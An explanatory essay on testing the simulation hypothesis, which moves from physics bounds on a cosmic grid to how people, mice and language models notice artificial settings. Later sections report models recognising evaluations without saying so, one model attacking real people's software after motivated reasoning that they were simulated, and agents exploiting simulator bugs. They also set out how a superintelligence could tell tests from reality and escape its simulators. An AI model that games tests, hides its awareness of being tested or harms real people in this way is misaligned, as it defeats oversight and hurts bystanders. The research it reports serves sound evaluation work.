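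Beane and colleagues also derived limits from the magnetism of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron, and from the strength of electromagnetism. Those limits allow spacings hundreds or thousands of times larger and mostly disappear if the simulators use a better method.

One weakness of the cosmic-ray bound is that the cap can't apply to composite objects. A well-thrown tennis ball has more than 10²⁰ electronvolts of energy, which is only 16 joules. Beane and colleagues assume that protons obey the same formulas as elementary particles, but a proton's quarks each carry only part of its energy. Measurements at the Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina also suggest that many of the most energetic cosmic rays are heavier nuclei. An iron nucleus divides its energy among 56 protons and neutrons, so if the highest-energy cosmic rays were iron, the grid could be more than 50 times coarser.

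### Gamma rays and a record neutrino

Photons are elementary, so they don't have this problem. Expanding the formula above for small *bE* shows that the grid reduces a photon's speed by a fraction between *b*²*E*²/6 and *b*²*E*²/4, depending on its direction. The fraction is tiny, but over a long journey it can add up to a measurable delay.

In October 2022, the LHAASO observatory in China recorded more than 64,000 photons, with energies of 200 to 7,000 GeV, from an exploding star about two billion light-years away. If the grid spacing were at the limit Beane and colleagues set, photons of 1,600 GeV would have arrived 3 to 5 seconds late. The LHAASO team sorted the photons into ten energy groups, compared their arrival times in steps of a tenth of a second, and found no delay that depended on energy. *Stringent Tests of Lorentz Invariance Violation from LHAASO Observations of GRB 221009A*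 (2024) reports a limit of 6.9 × 10¹¹ GeV on any slowing that grows with the square of the energy. For the cubic grid, 1/*b* must therefore exceed 2.3 to 2.8 × 10¹¹ GeV, so the grid must be two to three times finer than the cosmic rays required. *Lorentz Invariance Violation Limits from GRB 221009A* (Piran and Ofengeim, 2023) reports a similar limit from a separate analysis of the same explosion.

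These limits assume that astronomers understand when the explosion emitted each kind of photon. *Hierarchical Test of Lorentz Invariance with Gamma-Ray Burst Spectral-Lag Measurements* (2025) combines 32 explosions and allows for more uncertainty about the emission times. It reports no significant violation of Lorentz invariance either, but its limit is over 2,000 times weaker.

The limits also depend on the rules that the grid follows. *Bounds on QCA Lattice Spacing from Data on Lorentz Violation* (Mlodinow and Brun, 2025) analyses a cubic grid on which particles hop between points by quantum rules. On this grid, the change in light's speed grows in proportion to the energy instead of its square, so it is much larger at the energies astronomers can observe. If the light from the 2022 explosion travelled along a diagonal of the grid, the paper's formulas require a spacing of at most about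 10⁻³⁵ metres, slightly below the Planck length. If it travelled along an axis, its speed would not change and the explosion would set no limit. The same photons can therefore give limits that differ by a factor of nearly a hundred million for two cubic grids with different rules.

In February 2023, the KM3NeT detector under the Mediterranean recorded the most energetic neutrino yet. Vazza used it to choose a resolution for simulating the Earth. Adriani, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *KM3NeT Constraint on Lorentz-Violating Superluminal Neutrino Velocity*, estimated its energy at 220 million GeV. A neutrino travelling faster than light would quickly lose energy by producing electron-positron pairs. Since this one arrived with so much energy, the square of its speed can exceed the square of the speed of light by at most about 4 parts in 10²². Carmona, Cortés and Reyes (2025), in *Superluminal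 constraints from ultra-high-energy neutrino events*, corrected the calculation for the expansion of the universe and found a limit up to 40 times stricter if the source is very distant. Nobody has identified the source, and the energy estimate depends on an assumption about how many neutrinos exist at each energy, as Distefano (2026) explains in *KM3-230213A*.

This is an impressive test of relativity, but it doesn't tighten the limit on Beane and colleagues' grid, because that grid makes particles slower than light, not faster, and the neutrino's energy is hundreds of times too low to raise the cap. *The first 10 years of the HAWC Gamma-Ray Observatory* (2025) reports no sign that photons above 100,000 GeV decay. That doesn't tighten the limit either, because photons on this grid would decay only at energies about a million times higher.

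Lamoureux, Carmona and colleagues (2026), in *Lorentz-Invariance Violation with neutrinos from gamma-ray bursts*, compared 164 neutrinos with 746 exploding stars and other bursts. The data slightly favoured a delay proportional to energy, though chance would produce a preference this strong about 3% of the time. They found no evidence for the delay that the cubic grid predicts, which grows with the square of the energy. The favoured effect is also over a hundred times stronger than LHAASO's limit for photons, so it would have to affect neutrinos almost exclusively.

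### The pattern in the sky

Other new physics could also cause a delay, so a delay alone would not reveal a grid. Beane and colleagues considered a cubic pattern in the arrival directions of the most energetic cosmic rays much stronger evidence. The pattern would stay fixed relative to the stars and look the same after a quarter turn about any of the grid's axes. For example, more rays might arrive from eight directions arranged like the corners of a cube. An unknown field filling space could also make some directions differ from others, but the simplest such field would single out one direction instead of three perpendicular axes.

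Cosmic rays arrive unevenly. In 2017, the Auger team reported an excess of about 6% towards one side of the sky, for energies above 8 × 10¹⁸ electronvolts. At higher energies, observatories have reported smaller clusters, including one around the nearby galaxy Centaurus A. Neither pattern is cubic. A cubic grid looks the same from opposite sides, so it can't produce a one-sided excess. Some unevenness is likely even without a grid, because galaxies are unevenly spread and magnetic fields bend the paths of cosmic rays.

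The gamma-ray limit allows only a weak cubic pattern. With 1/*b* at 2.5 × 10¹¹ GeV, Beane and colleagues' formula implies that the cosmic-ray cutoff near 5 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts would vary by only about 1% between directions. That is probably too little to detect in the few thousand cosmic rays that observatories have recorded near that energy.

### Double slits and on-demand detail

In *On testing the simulation theory* (2017), Tom Campbell and co-authors looked for a different shortcut. They suppose that the host, like a video game, determines what happened only when information reaches an observer.

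Campbell and co-authors propose experiments that use the double slit. Particles sent one at a time through two slits build up a striped interference pattern on a screen, but the stripes disappear if something records which slit each particle used. Campbell and co-authors predict that the pattern depends on whether a person reads the record, which makes no difference in standard quantum mechanics. In one set-up, the experimenters look at the screen only after erasing the record, and the paper predicts stripes. In another, the experimenters see where each particle landed while they can still choose to save the record, and the paper predicts no stripes, even if they never save it.

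Standard quantum mechanics predicts no stripes in the full set of results in either case. Erasing the record can bring stripes back only in subsets of the particles, which experimenters pick out by measuring whatever held the record. One subset has bright stripes where the other has dark ones, so together they cancel. Earlier "quantum eraser" experiments showed this pattern. In other experiments, large molecules stopped interfering when they gave off heat radiation that revealed their position, even though nobody looked at the radiation. A confirmed result in Campbell's favour would have overturned standard quantum mechanics, which has not happened.

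A failed test would be only weak evidence against the general idea that a simulation computes detail on demand. The quantum formula for the pattern takes almost no computation, so a host could apply it whenever somebody looked at the screen. The host would have no reason to produce a different pattern depending on who had read the data.

### Gravity as data compression

In April 2025, the physicist Melvin Vopson published a derivation of Newton's law of gravity from a proposed "second law of infodynamics", under which a system's information content tends to stay the same or fall. On this view, gravity pulls matter together because one large object takes less data to describe than many scattered ones, much as a programmer would compress a file.

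That May, Sabine Hossenfelder criticised the paper in a video. According to Vopson's reply, *Response to Sabine Hossenfelder's Commentary on Vopson's Paper* (2025), she said that the paper contains mathematical errors and a misunderstanding of information, and that it contradicts established principles about entropy. Vopson answers that the video contains no explicit mathematical rebuttal, specific citations or reproducible counterexamples.

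When a gas cloud collapses into a star, there are fewer separate objects to list, but the gas heats up and radiates, and the total entropy rises. Describing the exact state of the atoms and the light therefore takes more bits than before. Collapse doesn't obviously save computation either, since simulations usually need shorter time steps where matter is dense.

Even if Vopson's derivation of Newton's law of gravity were flawless, it would not be evidence of a simulation. The law makes the same predictions whether or not it comes from a rule about information, so no measurement of ordinary gravity could favour his account. In 2010, Erik Verlinde also derived Newton's law from ideas about information and entropy, without assuming that the universe is a simulation.

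### What a null result excludes

The gamma-ray data exclude a uniform cubic grid with a spacing much larger than 10⁻²⁷ metres, if photons on it follow Beane and colleagues' formula. A finer grid covering the visible universe would have more than 10¹⁶⁰ points. Vazza calculates that the visible universe could hold at most 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ bits, so simulators with physics like ours could not store such a grid. Bostrom calls it "wildly computationally profligate" and expects simulators to instead use AI to generate plausible impressions from a crude model of each person's surroundings.

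Bostrom also points out that physicists already use improved lattice methods that remove this kind of trace. Beane and colleagues largely agree, except for the altered relation between energy and momentum and the cap that comes with it. Better methods can shrink the distortion at ordinary energies, but a uniform grid still has a shortest wavelength. Beane and colleagues conclude that simulators with finite resources must use a nonzero grid spacing, so discovery always remains possible in principle. Their conclusion follows only if the simulators use a grid. An appearance-only host doesn't have to move photons through space and could write believable arrival times into LHAASO's data files.

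Neukart and colleagues report Hossenfelder's broader argument that step-by-step algorithms usually conflict with the symmetries of Einstein's relativity. Physicists who looked for signs of such steps found none. This is a good reason to doubt that nature runs on a simple grid. The argument is weaker against simulators who know relativity and adjust the results to fit it, though they would have to do so consistently for every experiment.

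How much a null result should lower the probability that we are simulated depends on how likely a simulation is to be crude enough to leave a detectable trace. Suppose someone gives even odds that we are simulated and thinks these searches could detect 1% of simulations. After the searches find nothing, the probability of being simulated falls from 50% to 49.7%.

A positive result would also be hard to interpret. A cubic pattern in the sky would be strong evidence for a grid, but the grid could be natural. Mlodinow and Brun study grids as a possible basis of real physics. To attribute the grid to simulators, physicists would need evidence that a natural grid wouldn't explain, such as errors that match a particular way of rounding numbers.

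Bostrom still thinks evidence is possible. The simulators could announce themselves, for example by making a window with a message appear in front of somebody. Less directly, if our civilisation came close to technological maturity without meeting any great danger, extinction would be a weaker explanation for a lack of simulations, and the other two propositions in his argument would become more likely. He gives little weight to reports of glitches, because hallucination, faulty memory and fraud would produce them in a real world too.

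Preston Greene doubts that anyone should run a test that could show whether we live in a simulation. He argues that simulators who want to learn how unsimulated civilisations develop would lose interest in a simulated civilisation that discovered what it was, and might shut it down. Bostrom shares the worry, but thinks such a test would be hard to design because the simulators could fake its result.

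## Experiments on people, animals and AI models in artificial settings

A physicist who searches the sky for signs of a simulation's grid doesn't know whether there is one to find. Psychologists, neuroscientists and AI companies build their own artificial settings and know which observers are inside one, so they can count how often observers notice that a setting is artificial and how often they suspect that a real one is fake.

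### How much detail people use

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that Zheng and Meister's figure of about 10 bits per second measures how much uncertainty about the outcome a person removes each second, given a task and a set of possible actions. A fast typist produces about ten characters per second, and each character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. Movement, perception and memory tasks give rates of the same order of magnitude. Pressing a key slightly harder or blinking between keystrokes isn't counted, because it doesn't change the text.

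At 10 bits per second, 50 years of experience comes to 1.5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or about two gigabytes. But whoever runs the simulation can't save much computation by supplying only those bits, because they don't know in advance which ones a person will use. Someone reading a book ignores the wall until a spider runs across it, and the simulation then needs a wall that looks right. The estimate also leaves out everything a person sees without acting on it, and it doesn't measure which errors people would catch.

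The eye sees fine detail only within a degree or two of the point it is looking at. In 2012, Brian Guenter and colleagues at Microsoft Research tracked where people looked on a screen and drew only that area sharply, a method called foveated rendering. The computer calculated 10 to 15 times fewer pixels and ran five to six times faster. At the more cautious of two settings, people who saw both versions rated the foveated picture as good as the fully sharp one or better.

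The smallest detail a person can see is about one arc minute (a sixtieth of a degree) across at the centre of gaze, and the team's measurements imply that it grows by at least 1.3 arc minutes for each degree away from the centre. Twenty degrees out, the picture can therefore be more than 20 times coarser in each direction, so it needs less than one four-hundredth as many dots to fill the same area. Guenter and colleagues predicted a hundredfold speed-up for a wide display as sharp as the eye.

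That saving is small compared with the factor of 10²⁹ between simulating a glass of water as a fluid and simulating its atoms. It also applies only to rendering the image. Water at the edge of someone's vision still has to move correctly, because the person may turn to look at it, or photograph the room and examine the corners of the photo later.

### Telling generated video from real footage

People are a little better than chance at recognising AI-generated video. In November 2025, Xue, Qian and colleagues showed 973 American adults 18 silent clips each (*Sure Enough to Share?*, 2026). Half were real footage of everyday scenes, and half were clips of matching subjects made with the commercial generators Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. The viewers classified 62.5% of the clips correctly, close to the average of 62% they had predicted beforehand, but they placed themselves nearly 13 percentile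 points too high relative to other people. Individual scores ranged from 22% to 100%, but with only 18 clips per person, luck would account for much of that spread.

How well people recognise AI-generated video depends heavily on how the generator works. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, tested 87 people with no professional experience of AI or video production on 36 clips. Participants were right 60% of the time overall. They recognised 79% of the clips that a generator had animated from a still image, but only 49% of those in which AI had extended real footage beyond the edges of the frame. The rate fell to 43%, below the 50% expected from guessing, for clips made from a written description alone.

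*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports similar results for clips of disasters, wars and other crises, each generated from a real first frame. Human reviewers recognised 68.6% of the clips from freely available generators but only 52.9% of those from commercial ones.

Viewers did slightly better on physical scenes such as moving balls, averaging 66.4% in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026). The researchers also tracked the viewers' eyes and found that gaze depended on whether a viewer believed a clip was real, rather than on whether it was real. Viewers who mistook one generated clip for real had spent more time looking away from the part that was wrong.

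Somebody living in a simulated world would see far more than one clip. If all the clips come from the same source and a viewer's mistakes on different clips are independent, a viewer who is right 62.5% of the time can go with the majority of their judgments and be right about 90% of the time after 25 clips and 99.5% of the time after 101. For a viewer who is right 43% of the time, the majority is right only 8% of the time after 101 clips. More clips therefore help only a viewer who already does better than chance. Real viewers gain less because they tend to repeat their mistakes.

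Software doesn't reliably do better. The crisis study tested seven detection programs that had scored between 68 and 99 on older collections (guessing would score about 50). On the new clips, their average score ranged from 44 to 57, depending on the generator. A newer detector, Skyra, looked more promising but relied heavily on time stamps. It caught 34% of the clips from one generator when their lengths varied, and 96% when the researchers fixed the length at about five seconds. It also flagged clips of exactly five seconds from the other generators far more often than the rest. When the researchers replaced the time stamps with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged, that gap shrank from 48.6 percentage points to 1.5. Many of the generated clips in Skyra's training data had apparently been five seconds long.

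Viewers were also too suspicious of real footage of nature. Participants in a study by Sarfraz and colleagues recognised it as real only 48% of the time. The paper concludes that people are generally biased towards assuming that AI made a clip, but its averages don't support that, because participants attributed about 36% of the real clips and 57% of the generated ones to AI, which is less than half of the total.

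Most of these viewers watched a few seconds of silent video, and a brief look is the easiest thing to fake. None could walk around the object on the screen or pick it up.

### Mice in virtual reality

Neuroscientists have put animals into artificial worlds that respond to what they do. In *Spatial cell firing during virtual navigation of open arenas by head-restrained mice* (Chen, King and colleagues, 2018), each mouse ran on a polystyrene ball, with its head in a holder that could turn only left and right. Projectors showed a square room on screens around the mouse and on the floor. When the mouse ran, the ball rolled and the room moved past it.

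Eleven mice learned to find a reward in this room. The rewards came in sets of four. The first three appeared in random places with a visible beacon, and the fourth was always in the same place. The researchers gradually faded out the beacon for the fourth reward. After two to three weeks of daily sessions, the mice could go to the right place without a beacon. They also ran faster as they gained experience, as they did in a real box.

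Meanwhile, the researchers recorded the activity of place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. Of the 154 cells that behaved as place cells in both the real box and the virtual room, a typical cell fired over an area 1.44 times as large in the virtual room, and its firing depended more on the mouse's heading. Grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced points, had a pattern 1.42 times as wide in the virtual room. A brain rhythm that normally speeds up when a mouse runs faster sped up less there.

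Other signals hardly changed, including those from the cells that track head direction. When the researchers rotated the virtual room by 180 degrees, the firing patterns of all the grid and head-direction cells and 95% of the place cells rotated with it. The cells were therefore following the projected room rather than the smells or sounds of the laboratory.

Chen and colleagues think the wider patterns come from conflicting evidence about movement. The mouse's eyes and legs signalled that it was moving forwards, but its inner ear, which senses acceleration, did not. An experimenter who measured only whether the mice found the reward would have missed this. The mice also took straighter paths in the virtual room than in the real one, probably because their heads were fixed, and ran parallel to the walls more often.

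A wider firing pattern shows that the mouse's brain contains information about the difference between a real room and a projected one. The mouse may not be able to use that information, so the pattern doesn't show that it suspects anything. In *Place Cells in Head-Fixed Mice Navigating a Floating Real-World Environment*, Go, Rogers and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid the problem by replacing the screens with a real track that floated on air. The mouse's head was held still while it pushed the track around beneath itself. Many place cells fired consistently, even though the inner ear still had no forward movement to detect. Real surfaces within reach may supply part of what a projected room lacks.

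### Programs that exploited faulty physics

Learners much simpler than mice, with no beliefs, have found errors in simulated physics. In 1994, Karl Sims used artificial evolution to design virtual creatures built from blocks. His program tested many creatures, kept the ones that moved best and varied them. Sims warned that the evolving creatures would inevitably find and exploit any bug that leaked energy, or even rounding errors.

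A few years later, Robert Feldt used a similar method to design a controller for the cable that stops a landing aircraft. Some of the evolved controllers produced forces too large for the computer to store. The number rolled over to zero, so the program recorded a perfectly gentle landing. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiments of 2019, two teams of learning agents played against each other over millions of rounds. The hiders learned to exploit the way the physics engine handled contact between objects, and pushed the ramps out of the arena so the seekers couldn't use them.

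In each case, the learning process tried many variations and kept whatever raised the score. It works like a distinguisher that detects only useful errors, and it can find ones that a human tester would never think to look for. But it can exploit an error without recognising it as one. A creature that had always lived in Sims's world would have no reason to see free energy as a fault, because that would be how its world worked. Feldt could identify the zero as a mistake because real cables behave differently.

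### AI models that recognise tests

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, provide far more data than any animal. Before releasing a model, developers test how it behaves in invented situations, for example as an assistant with access to a company's email. Often a second model writes what the first one reads, including other people's messages and the output of software tools. This is an appearance-only simulation, and the model being tested may have as much computing power as the program producing its surroundings. Measuring evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested rather than used for real, therefore directly measures whether the model notices the simulation.

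*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Joe Needham and co-authors, 2025) was the first systematic measurement of whether models can tell tests from real use. Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model worked as an agent, using tools over many steps. Needham's team also recruited people for comparison, who scored 0.92, higher than any model's overall score.

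Li and colleagues repeated the measurement with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families. The top score can't be compared with the human score of 0.92, because the people read different transcripts.

The method also affects the scores. Needham's team chose five questions that worked well on one model and used them for all the others, which can lower a model's score by up to 0.08. A more serious problem is that transcripts of real use contain replies from many different models. Every model that Li and colleagues tested rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Differences in which model wrote the replies explained 11% of the variation in the ratings, when they should have explained none. Part of the models' apparent ability to recognise tests therefore comes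 from recognising a writing style.

The wording of the question also affects how often a model identifies a test. When asked about the purpose of transcripts from two collections of practical tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered that it was to measure performance. When asked where the same transcripts came from, it classified more than 89% of them as tests. Li and colleagues treat such scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, because the question itself is a strong hint.

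### Does the ability grow with size?

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, claim that models' awareness of being tested changes predictably with their size. They studied 15 models with between 270 million and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They used probes rather than questioning the models. A probe is a simple formula that estimates from a model's internal activity whether the text it is processing is a test.

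*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) tested this claim on 11 models from three families and found no such law. In two of the families, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the best probe's score either fluctuated or fell as model size increased. The signal's peak, however, moved from the later stages of processing in small models to the earlier stages in large ones. Chaudhary and colleagues had left out Qwen models because of anomalies that they linked to test questions in the training data. The later paper ran two checks and found no evidence that memorised tests explained its results, so the exclusion may have made the original trend look cleaner than it was.

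The commercial results don't isolate the effect of size, because newer models differ from older ones in training as well as size. Training clearly matters. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which mentioned being in a test in 20% of cases early in its training and 80% by the end, although its size didn't change.

### Noticing without saying so

A model can also register a difference without mentioning it, much as the mice's place cells fired differently even though the mice still found their rewards. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Counting only these disclosures would have suggested that the newer model recognized evaluations less often.

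*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to add type hints, a kind of optional label, to its code during tests but not in real use. If the labels appear and the model has written nothing about a test, it has recognised the test silently.

With ordinary models, researchers have to look for signs in the internal activity. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. For Claude Mythos 5.2, the company counted only transcripts in which the internal signs of test awareness were connected to a particular choice the model made. These made up 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic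 should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives almost no indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

The highest figure comes from *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. It draws on AISI's tests of models before release. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

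These percentages don't form a trend, because they measure different things. A model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is, and a model that answers correctly when asked might never have raised the question itself.

### More realistic tests

Testers who want to know how a model behaves in real use have reason to make their simulations convincing. If the model suspects a test, they need to know whether the task or the simulated environment made it suspicious. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by running ordinary tasks from real use in the simulated environment, so that any extra suspicion must come from the environment.

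Suspicion caused by the task itself may be impossible to remove. Testers often want to know what a model would do in high-stakes work that nobody yet gives it. A model that knows roughly what work it usually gets has good reason to doubt that such a situation is real, however well the testers simulate it.

The surroundings are easier to improve. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) spends more computation on each simulated event. The model that produces the surroundings drafts an event, receives criticism of its realism and revises the draft. Dwork and colleagues built imitation programs through similar repeated auditing, but they used a family of tests instead of a judge that isn't guaranteed to find every flaw. Some testers have also given the model being tested the instructions and tools it would have in a real product.

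The clearest measured gain came from reusing real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares handcrafted tests with simulated deployments, in which a model continues conversations that real users began. On three measures, GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in the simulated deployments was within 2.6 times its level in real use, and much closer to that level than in the handcrafted tests. According to the paper, even small mismatches with the real setting can make a model aware that it is being tested.

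Copying can't fully solve the problem, because it works only for situations resembling ones that real users have already been in. The copied conversation also carries the style of the model that took part in it. Li and colleagues tried to remove that style by having the model under test rewrite up to nine of the final messages, but the original model's effect remained.

Realism can affect a test's results as well as whether the model detects the test. In *Improving Evaluation Realism*, Kirk and co-authors gave Google's Gemini agents more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave, and the sabotage they measured fell to nearly zero. Some of the sabotage in cruder tests may therefore have been a response to the test.

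### What gives a test away

Models can use out-of-place material as a clue that they are being tested. In an early case from 2024, testers hid an irrelevant sentence in a long collection of documents and asked Claude 3 Opus a question about that sentence. The model answered, then suggested that someone might have inserted the sentence "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

Invented situations tend to be too tidy. For example, an AI assistant might open a mailbox and find a secret, a motive and a deadline within a handful of messages, with no junk mail or unfinished arguments. The company and its employees may have generic or oddly chosen names, and nothing seems to have happened before the test began. Li and colleagues cover several such features in one of their questions, which is whether the phrasing is spontaneous, the tone is informal and the follow-up messages react to what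 came before. However, they scored whole transcripts, so their results don't show how much any single clue contributes.

These are failures of social and textual detail. A model that only reads text cannot directly examine the atoms in a desk, and simulating them would not make the mailbox more convincing. The mailbox needs ten years of correspondence between people who remember, misremember and contradict one another believably. Inventing that correspondence is hard for the same reason as inventing virus genomes that fit one family tree.

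The models can spot such gaps because they were trained on a lot of text about how real people write and how testers design tests. Their scores therefore don't apply to a pure sim that has only ever seen tidy mailboxes.

### False alarms

The 96% figure means little unless we also know how often the same model has the same thought in real use. If it did so in 48% of real conversations, the thought would only double the odds that the model was in a test; at 1%, it would multiply them by 96.

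Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when tests are rare. The highest score that Li and colleagues measured for a model was 0.89. If that model's ratings of tests and of real use follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 80% of tests will also flag about 19% of real conversations. With one test in every thousand conversations, that would produce about 230 false alarms for each test caught.

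Some developers now measure this background level of suspicion. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the language model Beam states that it is being tested, during both safety tests and real use. In one set of safety tests, the rate was no higher than is normal for real use, except in the test where people try to trick the model into breaking its rules. According to the report, a model can be aware of a test without stating it, so a low rate is only weak evidence that the model was unaware.

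An agent that mistakes reality for a simulation can do real harm. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people unconnected with the test, and wrote that the people were simulated. To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the situation with simulated tools and varied the information the model had (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026).

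The model often gave reasons that didn't support its conclusion. For example, it took a file showing that somebody used an AI coding assistant as evidence that this person was an AI. The investigators listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason, all of which favoured the view that the person was simulated. As they added more evidence that the person was real, the model increasingly agreed, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But when they let it continue the task, it attacked just as often as before.

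The investigators call this motivated reasoning because Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation removed an obstacle to finishing the task. The model was right that it was in a test but wrong about where the test ended. In the same study, GPT-6 Astra correctly recognised the investigators' re-creation as a simulation so often that they couldn't trust the results, so they left it out of this part of the analysis.

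## Could a superintelligence be fooled?

Language models recognise many tests because testers make the invented mailboxes too tidy. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task, could look for much subtler mistakes. Some AI researchers still hope to restrain one by keeping it unsure whether its surroundings are real. They would train it in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat this several times. When the AI reached the real world and saw a chance to seize power, it might hold back in case this was another test.

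Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this plan in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think the AI would recognise the real world with great confidence, because the real world differs from any simulation the developers could build, in ways the AI could check.

### How an AI could recognise reality

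Reality is large enough to explain where the AI came from. It contains data centres that could have trained the AI, and an evolutionary history that could have produced the people who built them. The computer game Minecraft contains neither, and an AI living in it might wonder who wrote the English on the signs. Simulators could add a laboratory and a history, but the AI would then expect the laboratory's computers to work.

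Reality also has far more computing power than the AI uses. Suppose the AI runs at 10¹⁸ operations per second and rents a thousand times as much capacity for a checkable computation, such as factoring a large number. The host must then perform about 10²¹ operations per second, the combined speed of 455 LineShines. Developers who need most of their computers to run the AI couldn't supply that. Soares also suggests measuring the available computing power with fluid dynamics experiments, although turbulence is a weaker test because it is hard to check.

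The AI could also watch how a whole society responds to it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine it making a superhumanly clever trade on the stock market, after which people make a billion further trades within a day. Simulators could easily generate a billion dumb trades, but convincing ones would have to look like the work of many people, each with different information, reacting to a strategy that none of them had seen before. The AI could spot a fake only if it predicted people's reactions better than the simulators did, because simulators who predicted them equally well could fake the trades.

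Finally, reality has simple laws. Soares suspects that Minecraft's source code is more complicated than the laws of physics, because a game is full of arbitrary choices and exceptions. An AI in Minecraft could conclude that worlds this complicated occur mostly inside simulations. This reasoning works well for detecting games, but a good appearance-only simulation would show the AI the same simple laws that real physicists find.

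### When the agent outthinks its simulators

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) imagines simulators who are less intelligent than the people they simulate. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, one star per second. Over about seven weeks, these changes encode 4,194,304 binary digits, which form a picture of another universe. The next picture arrives ten years later. By comparing a few pictures, physicists work out much of the other universe's physics and conclude that their own world is a simulation running there.

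The aliens then try to teach the humans the sign for "rock", which suggests that the aliens aren't very intelligent. The humans pretend to be stupid too. They learn their way around the aliens' computer network and trick somebody into mixing chemicals, which gives them tiny machines of their own in the outside world. This takes half a billion years for the humans but only three days for the aliens.

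The humans in the story think roughly 60 billion times faster than the aliens, who never pause the simulation to check what the humans are doing. More careful simulators would do better, but they would still have to understand what they read in the inhabitants' minds, and the story plausibly portrays simulators who can't.

Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that an ideal reasoner would need very little data. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. The computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in 2023 that the video doesn't contain the necessary evidence. Two apples falling side by side accelerate downwards at the same rate and don't visibly approach each other. To someone who has never heard of the Earth, this counts against the idea that masses attract.

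titotal calculates that two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple ten billion times as hard. According to titotal, the attraction would move each apple by the width of an atom in ten seconds. That is about ten times too little, because titotal forgot to divide the force by the apple's mass, but no webcam could detect the corrected distance of a nanometre either. When Henry Cavendish measured this force in a laboratory, he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a specially built balance and a case to keep out the wind.

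Yudkowsky claims only that the AI would think of general relativity as a possibility, while titotal mostly attacks the stronger claim that the AI could infer it. Both accept that a bit can't convey information about something with which it has, in Yudkowsky's words, "correlation exactly zero". So if each observation is as likely in a simulation as in reality, no agent, however intelligent, can tell the two apart.

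A simulator has an advantage if it can restrict what the agent observes. titotal illustrates the article with pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics made by programs that contain no theory of gravity. An AI that had seen only a few such pictures would have to consider any rule a programmer could write as a possible law of physics. But titotal accepts that a real AI would have far more evidence. An AI that had read most of the internet would already know the results of Cavendish's experiment and millions of others, and everything it saw afterwards would have to agree with them.

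### Evenly matched

Simulators about as capable as the agent can understand what it is doing, but they need more computing power as the simulated world grows. Yudkowsky and Soares expect any superintelligence to approach the limits of technology fairly soon, so mature AIs that meet in space should be roughly equal in power. If the simulators' world has our physics, the agent can also estimate roughly how much computing power they could have. A host computer with the mass of Jupiter can't keep up with an agent that has turned several simulated Jupiters into computers and is running computations on them whose results it can check.

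An agent can therefore expand to test whether simulators with similar computing power are simulating its world, unless they stop it. Even without running a deliberate test, it would gradually become more confident that its world is not simulated as it settled other star systems, because fewer simulators would have the resources or motive to simulate so much. But it could never rule out simulators whose physics allows much more powerful computers.

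### A young AI and mature simulators

The agent loses these advantages if it has to make its decision before it can expand. Rolf Nelson proposed a version of this idea on a mailing list in 2007 and developed it in blog posts, including *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). Nelson wanted to persuade a rogue AI to let people live when they had no power over it. The AI would have to believe that it might be in a simulation run by a powerful friend of humanity, who would reward it for kindness and punish it for cruelty. Nelson admitted that no human would accept this argument but thought an AI might.

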